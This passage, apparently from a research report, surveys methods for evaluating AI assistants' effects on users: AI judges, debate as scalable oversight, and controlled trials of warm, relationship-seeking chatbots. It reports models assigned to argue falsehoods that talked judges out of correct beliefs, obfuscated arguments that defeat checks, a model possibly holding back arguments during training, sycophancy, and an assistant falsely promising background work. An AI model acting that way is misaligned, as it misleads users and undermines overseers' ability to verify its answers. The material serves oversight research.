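Next, 982 people ranked new answers. A given person preferred the answer that scored higher on the public's criteria a little over 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so this works out to a kappa of only about 0.2 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance). The criteria predicted the group's combined ranking better, matching it for about three in four pairs of answers.

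Public panels therefore suit decisions about an assistant's default behaviour better than decisions about somebody in a crisis, for whom the most popular answer may be wrong. They also cannot replace clinical knowledge. OpenAI has continued to use both public panels and clinical review. It consulted clinicians again for *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), a public test that more than 80 licensed experts helped to develop. The test covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and the kind of disagreement found in the panel is likely to matter more in these everyday cases.

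### What review costs reviewers and users

Human review moves some of the exposure to harm from users to reviewers, who read frightening messages and bad answers all day. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, a very small team at OpenAI has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing ones. One woman who did this work felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

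Clinicians are better prepared for such material than most people, but the usual protections for research participants don't cover them. Research on people normally needs ethics board approval. Jafari and colleagues' study was exempt because professional consultants were evaluating AI-generated text. Bentley and colleagues' study did not count as human-subjects research, partly because rating was part of the clinicians' jobs. The raters' welfare therefore depends on whoever employs them. Bentley and colleagues' raters had access to mental health support during the work. OpenAI does not mention any such support in its account of its own review.

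Both of those studies used invented users, so the raters read nobody's private messages. A company that wants to know what happens on its service has to look at some private material. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company's systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of people who can ban the account. If planned violence is as rare as psychosis and the detector is no better than the one in the example above, most of the conversations this team reads will come from people who are no danger to anyone.

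Leaving the messages unread is also risky, because a company can miss disturbing conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company did not see how widespread such conversations had become.

Privacy and safety have since come into conflict in another way. Some dangers become visible only over several conversations, so OpenAI now has a model write short notes about earlier signs of danger for ChatGPT to consult later. As a result, something a person wrote while in distress can affect how ChatGPT answers them in a new chat. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that clinicians advised on when to create the notes and how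 long to consider them. In internal tests of separate but related conversations, the notes improved safe answers by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

### AI judges of past conversations

People can read only a small fraction of ChatGPT's traffic, but language models can read millions of conversations. In Sheahan's study, AI judges found violations of the Model Spec about twice as often in past conversations where the user's mood had worsened as in others. In one conversation where it had worsened, the assistant promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

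A user's worsening mood can help reviewers choose which conversations to check, but checking only those would miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 2% of those 5,000 contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The 5,000 would contain 100 violations, and the other 95,000 would contain 950. Flattery would be especially easy to miss because it tends to improve people's mood. The method also needs a user's reaction, so it finds violations only after people have been exposed to them, and it can't be applied to a replay, in which no user sees the new answer.

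Some evidence suggests that AI judges are getting better at this work. Sheahan compared their 0-to-7 severity ratings with labels from human experts. GPT-5 agreed more closely with the experts than OpenAI's older models o3 and o1 did, and it was better at finding real faults without raising false alarms.

Bentley and colleagues found that four AI judges rating answers to people at risk of suicide agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77 to 0.82, against 0.77). This doesn't mean the judges are as good as clinicians. *What Users Cannot See* points out that a combined rating is easier to match than any one expert's, because combining ratings removes some of the experts' individual quirks.

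The judges' mistakes also matter more than their average performance. They caught only 77–85% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of high potential for harm. Rerunning a judge would help little, because each one gave almost identical ratings across five runs and would presumably miss the same answers. A jury of different models is not certain to help either. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) found that a single judge slightly outperformed a jury on answers to users with symptoms of psychosis.

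Other comparisons have also found that AI judges are too lenient. *CounselBench* (2025), for which 100 mental health professionals rated answers, reports that AI judges overrated the answers and missed safety concerns that the professionals had identified. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four AI judges with experts across 70,000 ratings and found that the judges inflated scores and were somewhat unreliable on safety. A developer can reasonably use AI judges to choose which answers clinicians should read, as long as the clinicians also read a sample of the answers the judges passed.

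Clinicians can correct an AI judge because they have more expertise than it does in what helps a person in distress. Reviewers with less expertise than the model need help, such as counterarguments to its answer generated by a second model.

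## Debate between models, judged by people

Reviewers can't judge an answer they don't understand. A reviewer without medical training can't easily tell whether an assistant has summarised the research on a drug correctly, and as models improve, specialists will also see more answers they can't check. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, because a model can often give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

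In a debate, a second model of similar ability argues for the opposite answer. The opponent points out flaws in the first model's argument, so the judge only has to recognise them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the procedure in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train models that know more than their trainers. Researchers have since tried it with hundreds of human judges, and their experiments also show how easily a model could mislead people. Only recruits who have agreed to judge the misleading arguments see them.

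### How a debate works

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so neither model gains by covering for the other.

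Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a photograph that the judge can't see. Alice truthfully says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Each may reveal one pixel. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. Bob needs another story, and each one commits him to more claims about the picture. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals, and the judge knows who was lying without having seen the photograph. When people played this game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

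A debate can be short because it follows only the disputed part of an argument. Suppose a debater claims that there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The opponent asks for separate counts for the two halves of the range, and the debater says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The second count is false, so the opponent challenges it, and the debater splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. After two more challenges, the debater is left claiming that 15 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Each challenge halves the range, so exposing a false count of the primes below a billion would take about 30 challenges.

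Irving and colleagues made this idea precise using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks. A single adviser can convince H of the answer to a question q if some argument x passes the check H(q, x). In a debate, x must also survive every possible reply y:

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts

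More rounds let the debaters make and answer more claims. With perfect debaters and enough rounds, the human judge can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in many board games. A single adviser can help the judge only with problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found.

Real debaters and judges are imperfect, and the method depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues, who state this assumption, ran only one formal experiment, using images of handwritten digits. The judge was a computer program that could see just six pixels of each image. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two opposing players chose them. The honest player's win rate fell to 74.4%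 if the liar did not have to name a digit at the start, which is why debaters must state their answers first.

Irving and colleagues also worried that human judges may side with whichever debater repeats what they already believe. And rewarding a model for being convincing sounds much like training it to deceive.

### Arguments too long to refute

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tried the game with people as both debaters and judges, and found several ways to cheat. For instance, a dishonest debater could use a word loosely and later insist on whichever meaning was convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the opponent later attacked, so it can't adjust its answers to suit the attack.

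The researchers had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a mistake that neither debater can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can say only that one of the many steps must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check ten chosen at random. The judge has a 1% chance of finding the false step, so the argument will pass the check 99% of the time, while a sound argument would always pass. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be sound or flawed, finding no error should raise the probability that it is sound only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.99), or 50.3%.

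Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A mathematical test shows that it has smaller factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find the factors, which is far too hard. A judge might spot the lie in this case because it looks so different from the proof. But Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones for every physics question they were studying.

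This exposed a weakness in the original theory, which assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) raised the same concern, because an honest debater under the 2018 framework might have to simulate an exponential number of steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) responds to the objection. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each claim is true and does not have to find a mistake. If the prover makes 100 claims that must all be true and the estimator gives each an independent 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). So the prover can no longer win just because nobody can find the false claim.

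However, an honest argument could also fail the same calculation. If the estimator had given each claim a 99.9% chance, the conclusion would have had a 90% chance of being true. A difference of less than one percentage point per claim decides the debate, and no estimator is that precise. The method therefore requires stable arguments, in which small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

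An honest prover can sometimes make an argument stable by giving independent evidence. Suppose a program passes five independent tests, each of which would catch a faulty program 60% of the time. A faulty program would pass all five about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If each test caught faults only 50% of the time, a faulty program would still pass all five only about 3% of the time, so the estimator can accept the program even if it is quite unsure how often each test catches faults.

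The proofs show that an honest prover can always win with a stable argument made of solvable parts, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. This largely answers the worry that dishonest provers can win through obfuscation. An honest prover still isn't guaranteed to win on every problem, because for some problems every efficient argument may be unstable. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that the procedure then gives no answer, which is safe but not useful. It also notes that the procedure lacks cross-examination, so a prover might still use a word in two senses without being caught.

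### Measuring how easily people are misled

To use debate as a test, researchers choose questions with known answers and assign one model to argue for the correct answer and another to argue for a wrong one. They then count how many judges choose the wrong answer. For comparison, they use consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed.

Consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use more than debate does, because people ask one assistant and get one side of the argument. It therefore better indicates how often people would believe a misleading answer in practice. It is also riskier for participants, who hear the false argument without the rebuttal that a debate would give them in the same session.

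Neither procedure measures how often a model misleads people of its own accord, since the researchers tell it which side to take. For that, a developer needs something like a replay of past conversations. The two kinds of evidence can be combined:

share of answers that mislead someone = share that are misleading × share of those that people believe

If a replay found misleading claims in 300 of every 100,000 answers, and people believed half of such claims, about 150 of every 100,000 answers would mislead someone. This estimate is rough, because a model ordered to argue for a falsehood may be more or less persuasive than one that includes it in an ordinary answer. People who don't know that an AI is trying to persuade them may also react differently from judges, who are on their guard.

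### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether a debate would lead people to the truth about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had strong opinions. They screened 650 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, and chose 68 judges. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of those views.

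The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then had three rounds with either two debaters or one consultant, during which they could ask questions. Afterwards, they answered again. GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants and had sources to cite. The consultant argued for the correct answer about half the time. After removing poor-quality sessions, Rahman and colleagues had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions, which took about 11 minutes on average.

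| Judges | Debate: correct before and after | Consultancy: correct before and after | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% and 70.1% | 61.4% and 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% and 71.1% | 63.4% and 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% and 69.0% | 59.3% and 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Debate raised the accuracy of both groups by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges only because consultants made those judges less accurate. The sceptics' lead of 4.7 points could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and more than half of it existed before the sessions began. Rahman and colleagues also tested directly whether the effect of debate differed between the two groups and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.13).

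The two groups started with similar accuracy because the claims were about details. Someone can be right that masks work in general without knowing how cloth compares with surgical material. Holding the mainstream view also didn't protect judges from a persuasive consultant. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 22.9% of their consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of their debates.

The sessions in which consultants argued for falsehoods provide the most direct evidence of how easily an assistant could mislead people. In 140 sessions, a GPT-4o consultant argued for the wrong answer to a judge who had the right one. The judge kept the right answer in only 49.3% of these sessions, so GPT-4o talked the judge out of it in about 71. It succeeded with mainstream judges 60% of the time. The judges were paid volunteers, but some may still have left with a new false belief about a disease.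 Experimenters who run such sessions should tell participants the correct answers before they leave.

Consultancy also made people worse at judging how much they knew. The Brier score measures this as the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and someone who was always 50% confident would score 0.25. Judges did worse than that after consultancy, scoring 0.335. After debate they scored 0.231, which is slightly better than 0.25, but they were still overconfident.

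Rahman and colleagues later added climate change as a second topic. They report in the published version that human judges did 4–10% better with debate than with consultancy across the two topics. Debate's lead on COVID-19 claims was about ten points, so its lead on climate claims was probably smaller.

### Is an opponent better than an honest adviser?

The size of debate's advantage depends on how often the consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment, combining the results for judges who started out right and wrong gives a final accuracy of 83.9% when the consultant argued for the truth and 37.4% when it argued for the falsehood. If h is the share of consultants who argue for the truth, then

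accuracy after consultancy = 83.9h + 37.4(1 − h)

With a consultant who is right half the time, people are right about 61% of the time, well below the 70.1% for debate. The two procedures are equally good when the consultant is right 70% of the time. If the consultant were right 95% of the time, people would be right nearly 82% of the time, and switching to debate would make them less accurate. This assumes that people would trust the consultant no more than they did in the experiment. In practice they might trust a usually reliable one more, which would make them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

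Debate reduces accuracy somewhat when the assistant is truthful, but prevents much larger losses when it isn't. It is therefore more useful when the developer doesn't know whether the assistant is honest, as with an untested model.

Earlier experiments had weakened consultancy in another way. In a 2024 experiment by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, debaters could read a passage that the judges could not see. Human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on hard reading questions, which Rahman and colleagues cite as evidence for debate. However, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, observe that debate's advantage in such experiments shrinks when judges can read the passage. Some of the benefit probably came from debaters quoting useful evidence rather than exposing bad reasoning.

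Elasky and colleagues designed a stricter comparison using AI judges. A strong model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its own solution, so it never had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct, with access to both the problem and the solution.

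Debate raised the judge's score in three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, debate had no detectable effect. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. Where debate failed, judges tended to take the critic's word and did much less checking of their own than they did without a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but a developer can check whether both conditions hold before relying on a debate.

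A single criticism provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If this also holds for people, reviewers could read an answer and one independent criticism instead of a whole debate, which would make large reviews much cheaper.

### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) reports a larger human study. An ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires approved the study, and all 507 participants gave informed consent. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. About half the participants began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and each participant judged only one case so that earlier debates could not influence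 their judgment.

Judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% correct (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Judges in the consultancy group went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance.

Of the 92 people, 38 answered correctly at first and 53 did at the end. With a group that small, the standard error is about five points, so the final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate corrected many false beliefs but didn't make people reliable judges.

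Carro and colleagues also tested whether a correction would transfer to a related question. For example, someone who had read a debate about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s might then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this was not significantly better than chance (corrected p = 1.0). They infer that the benefit transfers because the final scores on the debated and related questions were almost equal. But the margin of error on that difference ran from about −15 to +13 points, so the experiment doesn't establish this. Transfer matters for ordinary users because they may carry a mistaken belief from one conversation into many later decisions.

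Combining judges helped more. When several people read a debate separately and then voted, with confident judges' votes counting for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Voting is useful if a developer wants a correct verdict on an answer, but it is the wrong way to measure how many users a model would mislead, because each user uses the assistant alone.

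Weaker AI judges had mixed results. Accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, worse than guessing, for the small model Gemma-3-4B. Most of the stronger models already knew the answers, so they had far less room to improve than people. When Carro and colleagues instructed five of them to start from an assigned belief, which was false half the time, two improved significantly, GPT-4o by about 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 10. The contrast between people and models is therefore less sharp than the paper's title suggests.

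Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges could be more accurate than people. When given the background and beliefs of a human participant, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But it gave the same verdict as the human judge in only 66.1% of debates, so AI judges, like simulated users, can't reliably show how often people would believe a misleading argument.

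Weak judges may reach correct verdicts more often when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the two models change their minds and work together to find where they disagreed. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are generally trying to give reliable answers. They expect their method to be about as vulnerable as debate if a model is dishonest, so its better scores are little evidence of how well it would expose a misaligned model.

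### What debate would have to prove about a deployed system

A developer who relied on debate when deploying a system would have to show why good results in experiments should hold in use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe what this would require by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is a research assistant, slightly better than people, that an AI company uses internally. The company uses debate to train it to be honest, which they define as answering correctly.

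| What the company must show | What it would need |
|---|---|
| The model has learned to debate nearly as well as it can | Evidence that it isn't holding back strong arguments |
| A model that debates this well is almost always correct | A proof that obfuscated arguments can't win, and judges without large systematic errors |
| Its error rate stays low once it is in use | Debates about its real work, with regular retraining on the results |
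| The remaining errors can't cause a disaster | A setting in which a few mistakes do little damage |

Human trials mainly test how well people judge debates. Random mistakes should average out over many debates, but if most people make the same mistake, the model would learn to exploit it. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure. They suggest checking judges' verdicts against known answers in trial debates, but warn that people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects equally well.

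Debate is also a less reliable test if the model might hold back. A model might avoid its most effective arguments during training to keep training from changing how it uses them. If it did the same in an experiment, people would seem harder to mislead than they are. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to rule this out, and they say nobody can currently use their sketch to make a strong case that a system is aligned.

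A public chatbot would be harder to defend than the paper's research assistant, which works in a data centre with no outside connection. The damage a chatbot can do before the next retraining depends on ρ × k, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions made before retraining. An assistant that holds 100 million conversations a day and is retrained daily has a k of at least 100 million. If one of those conversations is with a person considering suicide, ρ may be the loss of a life. A low average error rate is not enough there, and retraining comes too late for the person who received the bad answer.

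The sketch also excludes questions that involve value judgements, which covers much of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a marriage or how bluntly to answer a friend. Debate can expose a false claim in the assistant's advice, but questions of value may have no agreed answer to score the judges against, as the disagreements among clinicians showed. A short session about one claim also misses harm that builds up over weeks, as does the replay of a single answer.

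## Controlled trials with consenting participants

To observe harm that builds up over weeks, researchers need people who will use a chatbot for that long. They can recruit volunteers for a randomised controlled trial. Like an A/B test, the trial assigns people to different versions by chance, but only after they have agreed to take part. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave volunteers a model they had altered to seek a relationship with its user. The researchers, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to know whether such a model makes people attached to it and whether that attachment benefits them.

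### Setting the dose

A drug trial can give one group twice as many milligrams as another, but a written instruction such as "be fairly friendly" sets a dose much less precisely. A participant can also undo the instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore used a steering vector, which changes the model internally.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer passes the next a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent what the model has worked out so far. A steering vector is a list of the same length that corresponds to one trait. The researchers trained theirs on about 10,000 prompts, so that adding it makes the model warmer and more personal and subtracting it makes the model colder and more formal. If h stands for the activations at a chosen layer and v for the steering vector, the altered activations are

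h + λv

λ is the dose. When λ is 0, the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. At +1, it jokes, simulates emotions and claims experiences it can't have had. At −1, its replies are impersonal.

This gave finer control than written instructions. Another model scored the answers for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Increasing λ by 1 raised the score by 2.39 points, while equivalent steps in written instructions raised it by 0.78 for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked for a change of style midway, for example to talk like close friends, the instructed models shifted by about 4 points and the steered model by less than 0.25. That test used strengths of ±1.5, beyond the range of the later trials.

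However, the vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5, so some of the effects on volunteers may come from flattery.

Before the month-long trial, 297 people in a calibration study rated and ranked conversations at different strengths (λ). They perceived the model as steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its answers remained coherent between −1 and +1, so the researchers kept to that range for the trial.

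### Four weeks of conversation

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults who matched the census in age, gender and race. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment determined which of five strengths each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

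The table compares the relationship-seeking versions (λ above 0) with the relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). Points are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session | +4 points |
| How helpful the model was, whole month | None detected |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6 points |
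| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

The friendlier versions' lead in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points to 4. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder versions rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, these changes add up to about 7 points, which is the whole drop.

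Sadness at parting grew by about 2 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Over the same month, participants felt less and less understood by the model. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to it, which took extra time. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session study, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

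People are sad to leave good friends, so sadness at parting isn't a bad sign in itself. But good friends usually improve a person's life, and Kirk and colleagues found no such benefit. The margin of error for emotional health ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, so the friendlier versions probably had very little average effect compared with the colder ones. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

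Engagement and attachment were highest at a strength of 0.5 rather than 1. Ordinary assistants are already uncomfortably close to that level. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score 100 models' answers to 100 prompts, and the median model released in 2025 matched a strength of 0.28.

Once a trial has linked the dose to its effects, a developer could use the same scoring to measure a new model's dose without any users and estimate its likely effects. The estimate would be rough, because the link comes from a single, fairly old model, and two models with the same score may differ in other ways that matter.

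### What a short test would have missed

A developer who compared these versions after one conversation would have seen an 11-point lead for the friendlier ones and might have released one of them. OpenAI relied on similar signs of early approval in its April 2025 A/B test of GPT-4o.

The researchers found the attachment and the lack of any benefit only because they also asked people whether they felt sad to stop, whether they felt understood and how they were doing in general. Running the test for longer would not have been enough, because the friendlier versions still led by 4 points after a month.

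On the first day, participants found the friendlier versions more engaging but no more helpful, and this hardly changed over the month. A developer with time for only a short test would therefore learn more by asking how engaging and how helpful each version is than by asking which version people like.

### How the researchers protected the volunteers

Kirk and colleagues were trying to make people attached to their model and expected that they might succeed, so they needed safeguards against that attachment.

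| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Approval by an Oxford ethics committee and a review process at the AI Security Institute | Researchers being the only judges of the risks they impose |
| Informed consent | Exposing people who never chose to take part |
| Adults only | Exposing children |
| Short sessions for a fixed four weeks | Unlimited use |
| A "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers | Trapping someone in a distressing conversation |
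| Weekly debriefs with health service pages or balanced news coverage | Leaving someone with an unanswered worry or a one-sided political argument |
| A long explanation and reading list at the end | Sending people away with false ideas about the AI |

The explanation at the end was important because the trial changed what people believed. After a month with the friendlier versions, participants rated AI 11 points higher on how conscious it seems and about 5 points higher on whether it really is conscious. A single session had no detectable effect on whether they believed AI is conscious.

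The button was less useful against attachment. Participants pressed it only for technical faults, even as they grew sadder about parting from the chatbot. People who are growing fond of a chatbot don't feel harmed, so a safeguard that depends on them noticing harm won't protect them from attachment.

The researchers also admitted people with poor mental health. Apart from age, they report in their Methods only checks for attention and engagement with the task, which mainly protect the data. They measured depression and anxiety at the start and could have used the scores to screen people or to monitor some more closely. Participants earned a bonus for each week they completed. Such bonuses reduce dropout, but they also give uneasy participants a reason to continue.

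Some participants liked the model less over time but grew sadder to leave it, which the researchers regard as an early signal of dependency. They calculated that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version of the model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. About 800 people got a relationship-seeking version, so the trial produced the pattern in about 35 people (800/23) who would otherwise not have shown it. These people were not necessarily harmed. The researchers looked only at the direction of each trend, so even a slight rise in sadness counted, and most people's lives probably went on as before. Still, the number is similar to the 24 additional victims in the earlier example of a live test, and these 35 had agreed to take part.

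### Twenty-eight days with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). They gave American adults a ChatGPT account and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

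People in the text groups used the standard ChatGPT, so the trial exposed them to little beyond what they could encounter in ordinary use. The voices followed special instructions, and the engaging voice had an unexpected fault. Automated graders flagged 14.2% of its messages for ignoring the user's boundaries, compared with 3.2% of messages in text. The researchers suspect that the voice may have interrupted people. Replaying old text chats would probably have missed a fault that depends on the timing of speech.

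The trial provides weaker evidence about the effects on people. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so they can't rule out other causes, such as holidays. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial with a better comparison, in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or social health, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

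In the ChatGPT trial, people who used the assistant for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. Voice users appeared less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after the researchers adjusted for time spent. The engaging voice kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text). The adjustment therefore partly undoes the random assignment, because a person who talks for six minutes by text may differ from one who talks for six minutes by voice.

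Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded people who, for instance, skipped three days in a row or sent too few messages. People who found the chatbot boring or upsetting were probably more likely to stop, so the results describe those who were willing to continue. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who had at least one session.

The researchers in the ChatGPT trial obtained ethics approval and consent, and offered mental health resources after every survey. They also monitored daily use for extreme cases and found none. This monitoring was the trial's one advantage on safeguards, because it can detect problems that participants don't recognise or don't want to report.

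### Taking the assistant away

In a deactivation trial, researchers pay people to give up a technology they already use. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked the participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

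After two weeks without AI, people were less lonely than those who had given it up for a day (β = −0.10, p = 0.028). The effect is small, a tenth of a standard deviation of loneliness at the start, which would move someone from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the trial ended, when people could use AI again, the difference was −0.16 standard deviations. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues found no effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

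Participants knew how long they had to abstain from AI, and those who expected a break to be good for them may have rated themselves as less lonely because of it. In the two-week group, 14% did not complete the final survey, compared with 26% in the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. Among those in the two-week group who completed the survey, 19% had used AI when they weren't supposed to, which probably made the measured effect smaller.

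The result also helps interpret the ChatGPT trial. If more minutes a day made people lonelier, giving up AI should have helped heavy users most. It helped them no more than it helped lighter users, which suggests that loneliness leads to heavy use at least as much as the reverse. However, everyone in the deactivation trial used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial had no very light users. People who had held their accounts longer benefited more.

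The reduction in loneliness also doesn't contradict the relationship-seeking trial, which found no effect on social health. Kirk and colleagues compared a warm AI with a cold one, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared having AI with mostly not having it. Both warm and cold assistants could take up time that people would otherwise spend with others.

Deactivation exposes nobody to a new model's faults, and it can reveal the effects of years of use. It still carries some risk because a person who relies on the assistant for comfort loses it abruptly. It also can't test a candidate model, because nobody has been using one. A developer could use deactivation to find out whether a product already on the market is harming people, then check the next version for the same cause.

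### The people and harms that trials miss

Severe harms are too rare to appear in trials of this size. At the weekly rates OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT, a group of 2,028 typical users would include one or two people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and about three with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, reports a similar difficulty with emotional use, which is concentrated in such a small group that its effects may not show up in an average.

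Participants in the relationship-seeking trial reported no serious harms. For the roughly 800 people with the friendlier versions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/800, or about 1 in 270, on the rate of serious harm. A service with 1.2 billion users would harm 4.5 million of them at that rate. The trial can't rule this out, even if every participant would have reported a serious harm.

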